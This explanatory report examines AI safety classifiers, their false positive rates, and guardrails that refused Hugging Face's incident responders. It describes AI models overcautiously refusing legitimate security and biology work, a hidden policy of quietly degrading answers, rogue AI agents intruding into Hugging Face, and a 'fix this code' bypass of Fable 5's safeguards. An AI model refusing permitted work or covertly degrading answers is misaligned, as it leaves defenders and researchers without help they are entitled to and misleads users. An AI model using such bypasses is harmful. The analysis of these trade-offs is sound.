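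The new version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses much less computation because a simple probe screens conversations first. The probe uses calculations Claude already makes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block. Because the probe only refers conversations for a second check, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. Blocking everything it flagged would mean refusing about 550,000 of every 10 million requests, compared with about 5,000 for the full system.

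How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic calculates a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the old system, which refused far fewer requests than the original, so the fall from that baseline is smaller.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old classifiers | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attacks | Real requests refused |
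|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, as rebuilt in 2026 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Refusals fell by 87% compared with the original system, but by only about a third compared with the rebuilt one. The two intermediate designs refused even fewer requests than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why the original system's refusal rate was 0.38% and the rebuilt system's was 0.073%. They set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, which may have been a more lenient setting than the original's. The refusal rates also come from different periods and models, so small differences between them aren't very informative.

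The computing figures are more consistent with each other. The 3.5% in the table is a share of the compute used by the old classifiers, which was 23.7% of the compute used to run the model. Multiplying the two gives 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports. That estimate is for Claude Opus 4, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the table row that uses the most compute. Compared with the old system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

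The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores requests without acting on the scores. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. Nobody appears to have labelled the flagged requests, so some may have been dangerous. The false positive rate can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

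To test security, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer eight questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight.

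That is a good result, but one weakness is too few for a precise comparison. The rebuilt old system had 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the two tests. Paid testers found no attack that got the design with two classifiers in sequence to answer every question, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools.

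### Why most blocks are wrong

A production classifier can reduce performance by hundredths of a percentage point, while defences in tests reduce it by tens of points. One reason is that the classifiers screen for a single narrow kind of danger, whereas a defence for agents has to judge every instruction in every web page and email. Another is that researchers pick tasks likely to expose a defence's mistakes, while most real requests to Claude have nothing to do with weapons.

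Even a false positive rate this low doesn't remove the problem that harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its control catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest:

correct blocks = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false blocks = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

share of blocks that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The two rates resemble those of two different generations of Anthropic's classifiers. The first blocked about 95% of the jailbreaks in a test, and the second flagged 0.05% of real requests. The number of harmful requests is invented and has a large effect on the answer.

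| Harmful requests in 10 million | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |

Even if the control in the first row caught all 100 harmful requests, only 2% of the requests it blocked would still be harmful ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would raise that share to 16%. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence than a single flag before reporting blocked users to the police or closing their accounts.

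The control can still be worth using despite the low share. Stopping 95 people from getting help with a weapon could easily justify 5,000 refusals if most of those users can rephrase the question and carry on, and if the 95 can't get the same help elsewhere.

But the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million requests come from people who work with dangerous chemicals or diseases, and all 5,000 false blocks fall on those requests. The average rate of wrongful refusal would still be one in 2,000 requests, but these scientists would have half of their requests refused.

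## When do security controls make people less safe?

A security control can make people less safe by stopping someone who is trying to protect them. Most wrongful blocks don't raise anyone's risk of harm, but the false positive rate counts them the same as those that do. If a classifier refuses to tell a student how a type of ransomware encrypts files, the student loses ten minutes finding a textbook. If it refuses the same question from a technician while that ransomware is spreading through a hospital, patients may wait longer for scans and test results.

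To tell whether a security control made someone less safe or only inconvenienced them, we need to know what they were trying to prevent and whether they could get the same help elsewhere in time. A provider can rarely learn this from a single request.

### How safety and security measures interact

Engineers who design industrial systems faced this problem before AI companies did. They usually call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against attackers "security". Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou (2010), in *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)*, distinguish four relations between safety and security. The examples in the table are illustrative.

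| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One requires the other | A tool that recommends drug doses is safe only if outsiders can't alter it |
| Mutual reinforcement | One strengthens the other | A log of an AI agent's actions helps staff find both intruders and software faults |
| Antagonism | One conflicts with the other | A door that locks automatically keeps thieves out but can trap people in a fire |
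| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting a hospital's payroll doesn't change how its ventilators work |

The same security measure can make people safer in one situation and less safe in another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain and then crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Judging the doors fairly means counting both those deaths and any hijackings the doors have prevented.

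*Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies a method to a pipeline that ranks the ways a dangerous failure could happen, whether by accident or attack. Engineers can use the ranking to compare their options when safety and security requirements conflict. The ranking is only as accurate as the estimates of how likely each failure or attack is, and AI companies have few such estimates.

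### How a control can cause harm

Some controls block protective work outright. In spring 2026, a researcher who writes the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain part of a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. The worm searched victims' machines for login tokens to AI coding tools, including Claude Code. Claude Code refused. Someone who wanted to copy the worm could have asked the same question, so the wording alone didn't show whether the request was protective.

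Other controls permit the work but delay it. Suppose an AI agent guards a company's servers and needs a manager's approval to disconnect one. If an attack begins at 3 a.m., it continues until the manager wakes up.

People also work around controls, sometimes in ways that harm their work. If a chatbot keeps rejecting an analyst's log, the analyst might delete the commands that look dangerous and submit the rest. The chatbot could then write a clear summary of the intrusion that leaves out how the intruder stole a password.

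A control may also push people towards a less protected or less capable system. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a block message from Claude Code that suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. An older model may miss a flaw that a newer one would find. If it also has looser safeguards, an attacker can make the same switch to take advantage of them.

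Finally, a control can overload the people who read its alerts. Suppose that each day a company suffers five attacks and its analysts can read 100 alerts. Its old detector raises 50 alerts, three of them real, and the analysts catch all three. A more sensitive detector would do better in a test because it flags all five attacks, but it raises 500 alerts, and analysts who pick 100 of them at random will catch only one attack on average.

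The July intrusion into Hugging Face involved a related failure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the attack set off alerts, but the monitoring failed to raise their priority or connect them while the attack was running. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

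### How guardrails blocked Hugging Face's responders

After Hugging Face detected the intrusion, its team needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct their order, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team began with leading commercial models, which run on the providers' computers.

The providers' guardrails blocked these requests. The log contained real attack commands, code for exploiting software flaws, and traces of how the intruder controlled the compromised machines, so it closely resembled what an attacker might submit. In its first account, Hugging Face wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It named the models only in its later technical report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as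 Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure and completed the analysis.

Hugging Face has not published how long the refusals delayed its log analysis. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and described the completed analysis on 16 July, so if the analysis began around the time of the cut-off, the refusals could have delayed it by three days at most. The delay was probably much shorter, because Hugging Face says that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

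The harm from the delay depends on whether the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, as saying the company contained the attack "very quickly" with GLM-5.2. That suggests the analysis helped to shut the agents out. If so, the refusals may have given them extra time. But Hugging Face's account describes the blocked work as forensic analysis, which often continues after an intruder has gone. A delay at that stage would have postponed tasks such as deciding which credentials to replace and whom to warn.

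Nobody has documented a loss that resulted from the refusals, and Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found.

The switch also had advantages. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left Hugging Face's systems, and Jernite said the commercial models had been slower and more expensive. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and staff who know how to run large models. A small hospital whose chatbot refused to read its logs would have far more trouble setting up a replacement during an attack.

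### What the refusals mean for guardrails

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an active incident. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business depends on open models. In its written disclosure, the company was more cautious and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

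There are good reasons for the guardrails. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent cases had tricked models into helping them by presenting the work as defence. A model that believed everyone who claimed to be responding to an incident would therefore help some attackers too. Anthropic had chosen to accept many false alarms. In a 30 June statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, it said it had set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were likely benign.

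Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by CNA, argues that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage if attackers have capable models without restrictions. This objection is serious and gets stronger as open-weight models improve. But the Hugging Face case can't show how many attackers the guardrails stop, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards and so never had to get past the guardrails that customers face.

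Another analyst quoted by CNA, Shrenik Kothari, proposes giving users different levels of access instead of the same refusals. OpenAI took this approach after the incident, announcing on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which reduces refusals for approved defenders. By then the agents had been locked out for eight days, and the models Hugging Face named were Anthropic's. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

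### Access schemes for verified defenders

Anthropic already had a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. In July, the company aimed to decide on applications within two business days, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. If a responder had applied on Saturday 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, an approval on Tuesday evening would still have met that target, a day after the attack ended. The scheme also didn't cover Fable, and it wasn't available to customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

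Helton waited a few days for approval, but the AppSec Santa researcher applied at noon and was approved at 3:27 p.m. the same day. Claude then answered essentially the same question about the worm. This is good evidence that verification can remove a wrongful block, though the researcher had published work and wasn't responding to a live attack. Two cases aren't enough to tell how long a typical applicant waits or how many legitimate applicants Anthropic rejects.

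Both companies have since expanded their schemes. The table compares the level of access each offers for incident response, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI help pages.

| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations, governments and individuals |
| Target for a decision | Two days | None published |
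| Newest models | Includes Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards |
| After approval | An administrator must turn it on for some types of account | Off until an administrator and user turn it on |
| Work for other organisations | Needs separate approval, which takes about a week | Not allowed in customer-facing services; analysing others' systems needs their permission |

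The rules on work for other organisations matter because many victims call in outside specialists. If a clinic hires a security firm on the day of an attack, the firm needs Anthropic's approval for client work before it can use its special access on the clinic's logs. A firm that got approval months earlier could start at once.

Both companies warn that approved users may still be blocked from doing legitimate work with the model. In August, OpenAI said that applicants who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal. It also said it had removed some people's access after finding a technical error in its verification process, and those people had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access. Losing access during an incident could be worse than never having had it, because a team that relies on the model may have no replacement ready.

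Neither company appears to have published how often its scheme helps during a real emergency. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but enrolment is a poor measure of whether a team can do its work during an attack. An approved hospital might find that only an administrator who is away can turn on its access.

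Organisations with few security staff may find it more practical to get approval in advance through a shared body. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which provides threat intelligence and incident support to thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals and water utilities. Larger organisations can also keep a backup model that runs locally. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends this, along with testing AI tools on real malicious material before an incident.

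### Slower heart care after hospital data breaches

The best-known estimate of deaths linked to security measures comes from hospitals and doesn't concern AI. *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) matched a federal register of data breaches to quality measures for 3,025 American hospitals from 2012 to 2016. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30-day mortality rates* that 311 of these hospitals had suffered a breach.

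After a breach, regulators may require a hospital to tighten its security, for instance with longer passwords or computers that log staff out sooner. Choi and colleagues suspected that such changes slow urgent care. They used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing changes over time at breached hospitals with changes at other hospitals. They measured the time from a patient's arrival to an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days.

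Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) reports that the time to an electrocardiogram rose by as much as 2.7 minutes at breached hospitals, more than a quarter of the ten minutes that guidelines allow. The death rate among heart attack patients rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, which is at most about one extra death a year at a hospital that treats 250 heart attacks annually.

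Better treatment cut the heart-attack death rate by about 0.4 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2014. HIPAA Journal quotes the study's conclusion that a breach effectively erased a year of that progress.

It is uncertain whether the new security procedures caused the deaths. Eric Johnson, one of the researchers, noted that delays and deaths kept rising for about three years after a breach, which fits a slow process of investigation and repair better than the data theft itself. But he acknowledged that the team couldn't determine exactly what caused the increase or which security measures might be responsible.

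An earlier paper, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), suggests that breaches may disrupt the computer systems that care relies on, and that the cost of repairs may take money away from patient care. A shortage of money could last for years, so the timing doesn't rule out that explanation. The size of the delay is also puzzling, because typing a longer password takes only seconds. An average delay of more than two minutes would require several slow steps, or very long waits for some patients.

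*Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (2025) found the opposite. It compared breached hospitals with similar unbreached ones, using nearly 1.3 million admissions to 12 Florida hospitals between 2013 and 2017. In the long run after a breach, the share of heart-attack patients who died in hospital fell by one percentage point (95% range: 0.06 to 2), and patients waited about half an hour less in the emergency department before admission. The study suggests that breached hospitals improved their computer systems more generally.

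The Florida study is weaker evidence than its number of patients suggests, because it includes only 12 hospitals. A new cardiac unit or a change of management at one or two of them could affect the result. The national study covers far more hospitals and follows patients for 30 days, so it is better evidence about the average breach. But neither study isolates the effect of the security procedures. Researchers could isolate it by comparing hospitals that introduced quicker logouts at different times for reasons unrelated to a breach, and recording how long staff waited for access.

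Johnson suggested that hospitals might need a "break glass" function, which lets staff override a security barrier in an emergency. An AI provider could similarly let verified organisations lift a block immediately. The provider would need to review the logs within minutes or hours of each override, because an attacker who stole a verified account could use it too.

### Measuring the cost to safety

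A developer that wants to know how often its controls obstruct protection can start with the refusal rate on protective requests:

refusal rate on protective requests = protective requests refused ÷ protective requests made

The developer's records will probably understate how much security work its model's refusals disrupt. Hugging Face moved its log analysis to another model after the first refusals, so the first model's developer would have seen only the requests made before the switch. If a team has 1,000 log excerpts to analyse and gives up after five refusals, the developer records only five failures.

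A fixed test would avoid this error. Hospitals, banks and security firms could collect logs from past incidents, remove private details, and submit the same logs to each new model. They should record a fallback model's answers separately and check them for accuracy, because a wrong answer about which password an intruder stole may do more damage than a refusal. The test would also need malicious requests on the same subjects, since a model that accepts everything would score perfectly on the protective ones.

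A refusal matters more if it gives an attacker time. The second measure is therefore the added time to contain an incident:

added time = time to containment with the control − time to containment without it

Nobody can observe how long the same incident would take to contain both with and without a control, but researchers can estimate the difference with an exercise. They could give 40 security teams the same simulated intrusion, randomly assign half of them a model with standard safeguards and the other half a model with reduced refusals, and compare how long they take to shut the intruder out. The average delay can be small even when some delays are long. If a control adds four hours to one incident in ten and nothing to the rest, the average delay is 24 minutes.

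The harm from a delay also depends on what the attacker is doing. If an intruder is copying 500 patient records an hour, a three-hour delay exposes another 1,500. If the team has already shut the intruder out, the same delay may cost little more than overtime, although it will also delay telling patients that someone has their records.

For this reason, the third measure is what happens to the people the organisation serves. A hospital would count deaths and missed treatments, and a bank would count customers' losses. Intermediate measures such as the time to an electrocardiogram can reveal a problem sooner, but they are still only proxies for harm. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask organisations in their access schemes to report after each incident whether a block delayed them, for how long, and what their patients or customers lost. They would also need to ask rejected applicants, who may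 have suffered the longest delays.

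## How do developers decide how strict a control should be?

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the control blocks it. Lowering this threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does, and developers have little data on that.

### Weighing missed attacks against false blocks

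One way to compare controls is by their expected loss:

expected loss = (missed harmful requests × chance that each leads to harm × size of the harm) + (false blocks × cost of each) + running costs

The chance of harm should cover only harm that wouldn't have happened anyway.

In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. Each harmful request that gets through has a 1% chance of leading to harm, and each false block costs someone $20. The developer can choose between two controls that cost the same to run. All these values are invented.

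| | Lenient control | Strict control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Expected number of harms | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| False blocks | 5,000 | 380,000 |
| Cost of false blocks | $100,000 | $7.6 million |

On average, the strict control prevents 0.04 more harms than the lenient one, but its false blocks cost $7.5 million more. It is therefore worth choosing only if a single harm costs more than about $187.5 million ($7.5 million ÷ 0.04). For a $10 million theft, the expected loss is $0.6 million with the lenient control and $7.7 million with the strict one. For a $1 billion blackout, it is about $50 million with the lenient control and $18 million with the strict one.

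Developers can estimate the first two rows of the table by testing. They know much less about how often a harmful answer leads to harm, or how badly a false block affects the person who receives it. The next table shows how large a harm must be to justify the strict control, for different values of those two quantities.

| Chance that a missed request leads to harm | False block costs $2 | False block costs $20 | False block costs $200 |
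|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $187.5 million | $1.9 billion | $18.8 billion |
| 1% | $18.8 million | $187.5 million | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | $1.9 million | $18.8 million | $187.5 million |

None of these values is obviously unreasonable, yet the break-even point ranges from under $2 million to almost $19 billion. Two developers with identical classifiers and test results could defensibly choose very different thresholds, one strict and the other lenient.

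The developer also bears only part of the harm from missed attacks and false blocks, so self-interest can push it toward either a lenient or a strict control. Missed attacks mostly hurt outsiders, such as the patients of a hacked hospital, while false blocks mostly hurt users. Suppose a harm would cost society $1 billion but the developer only $50 million in damages and lost business. If the developer bore the full $20 for each false block, it would choose the lenient control, although the strict one is better for society. But if most blocked users stay and each false block costs the developer only $1, its break-even point falls to about $9.4 million and it would choose the strict one.

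### Cautious thresholds for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide how strict the controls on Claude Fable 5 should be. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted partners because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

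At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. They would sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks. The company says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets the classifier to accept requests slightly more suspicious than usual, a wide margin means those requests are still very unlikely to be dangerous.

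Expected loss can justify blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless. With a harm of $187.5 million and the other values in the example, a missed harmful request costs $1.875 million on average, about 94,000 times as much as a false block. A developer minimising expected loss would therefore block any request with more than about a one in 94,000 chance of being harmful.

A fallback model strengthens the case for a strict threshold because it lowers the cost of each false block. If an answer from the older Opus 4.8 reduces that cost from $20 to $5, the break-even harm falls from $187.5 million to about $47 million. This argument holds only if Opus 4.8 can't give attackers the same help.

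Anthropic's evidence for the strength of the safeguards came from tests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Fable 5 complied with none of another partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

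Users began complaining almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions. A writer for Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal answer.

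### A fallback rate is not a false positive rate

Some people took Anthropic's figure of under 5% as a measure of the classifiers' mistakes. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Varin Khera, co-founder of a security company, who said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and that his team had seen significantly more legitimate security prompts flagged than that.

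The fallback rate is the share of all sessions in which the classifiers flagged at least one request. Unlike the false positive rate, it counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct flags.

Suppose 1,000 users each have one session of 20 requests. The classifier flags one request in each of 50 sessions, and ten of those 50 requests are harmful. The fallback rate is 5% of sessions. If no other requests are harmful, the false positive rate is 40 out of 19,990 harmless requests, or 0.2%. Khera's figure could therefore be far too high for requests as a whole.

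For people in the affected fields, it could be far too low. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published test, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 from MMLU, a standard academic exam for AI models. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

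The test's overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many subjects of each kind the test included. The biology result is more informative, even with only 15 questions, because blocking all 15 would be unlikely unless the true rate for such questions was above about 80%. A service with few biology students could block nearly all of their questions and still have a fallback rate under 5%.

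The write-up calls the biology result a "mis-fire", but Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, if a company intends to block all virology, blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question isn't a false positive, even though she loses as much time as she would if the block were unintended.

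### Safeguards that users couldn't see

At launch, Anthropic handled requests related to building frontier AI models differently from other requests. When Fable 5 detected such work, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which listed methods such as changing the user's prompt or steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

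AI researchers objected strongly to Anthropic's covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic changed the policy within two days. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics called the policy "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

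Anthropic explained why it originally chose a hidden safeguard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic also said that a hidden safeguard can make very few mistakes because it can target a narrower set of requests.

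That reasoning is based on the number of false blocks and leaves out the cost of each. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may trust it and build on it. For example, 3,000 visible blocks at $20 each would cost $60,000, while 300 hidden ones that each waste a day of an engineer's time, worth $800, would cost $240,000. Users would also have reason to doubt Fable 5's other answers, since they couldn't tell which ones Anthropic had weakened.

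### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. For almost three weeks, the suspension in effect falsely blocked every harmless request that people would have sent to Fable 5.

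The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, for her opinion of the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

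Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker who lost access to this technique could get equivalent help from another model, so blocking the technique probably prevented very little harm.

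Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate.

The new classifier is easier to understand if Anthropic was also trying to avoid another suspension. A developer that fears another government order may choose a stricter control than the danger to outsiders would justify. OpenAI faced similar pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

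### Moussouris's objection

Moussouris argues that the researchers' requests worked because they were ordinary defensive work. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She believes no developer can remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at protecting software. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. According to CyberScoop, she was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the export controls.

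Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published after Fable 5 returned, argues that the new classifier made things worse. Defenders spend their days debugging, so sending that work to a weaker model leaves their systems exposed for longer. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign or open-weight models. Access schemes for verified defenders help some organisations, but the article predicts that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

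She compares the policy to the export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Because the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, software companies shipped browsers with weak encryption, which made it easier for criminals to steal data. The comparison supports her claim that restricting a technology can hurt its legitimate users. It fits Fable 5 less closely, because encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a model that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

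Anthropic's tests support her case for the technique in the Amazon report. Her case is weaker for the most advanced skills, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack, where Mythos 5 is more capable than the models attackers can easily get. She expects many foreign and open-weight models to match it within months. If she is right, a strict threshold will prevent less harm over time but hinder defenders just as much, which would be a reason to give it an expiry date. She doesn't estimate how much time defenders have lost, and Anthropic hasn't said how many attacks the margin stopped.

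Anthropic has proposed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The first question addresses the counterfactual, and the "fix this code" technique would presumably score low on it. The other three help estimate how many people could use a jailbreak and how often they would succeed. Scores like these could make responses more consistent, but they are still rankings, and a developer would need evidence from real attacks to use them to estimate the probability of harm.

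### Fewer biology requests blocked

Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier on 7 August and reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Users should notice the difference mainly in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and in clinical work by doctors and nurses.

To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

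Anthropic defends the original block by arguing that misuse of biology could be catastrophic and that the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

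The second argument is good if the alternative really was a delay. A biologist who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before Fable 5 existed, while a programmer gains a better model. But avoiding a delay didn't necessarily require such a broad block. Anthropic removed 85% of biology fallbacks in about two months, so it apparently judged that much of what it had blocked was safe to allow.

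The 85% drop in fallbacks also doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests, since a developer could get the same drop just by raising the threshold. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no rate before or after the change. With the values in the first example and a harm of $187.5 million, if the revised classifier missed one more harmful request in every 10 million, it would have to avoid about 94,000 false blocks to be worth it.

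Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of mistake. Anthropic chose an even wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

### What a benchmark score measures

Strict controls also make it harder to tell how capable a model is. Benchmarks run without safeguards test a version of the model the public can't use, while scores with safeguards on can change whenever the developer adjusts a threshold. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testing organisations dealt with this in June.

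Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions and published a blended score. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis index with 64.9, although Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks. Vals AI published two scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI's results for Fable 5 | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals count as failures |
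|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Rank on GPQA Diamond | 2nd | 94th |

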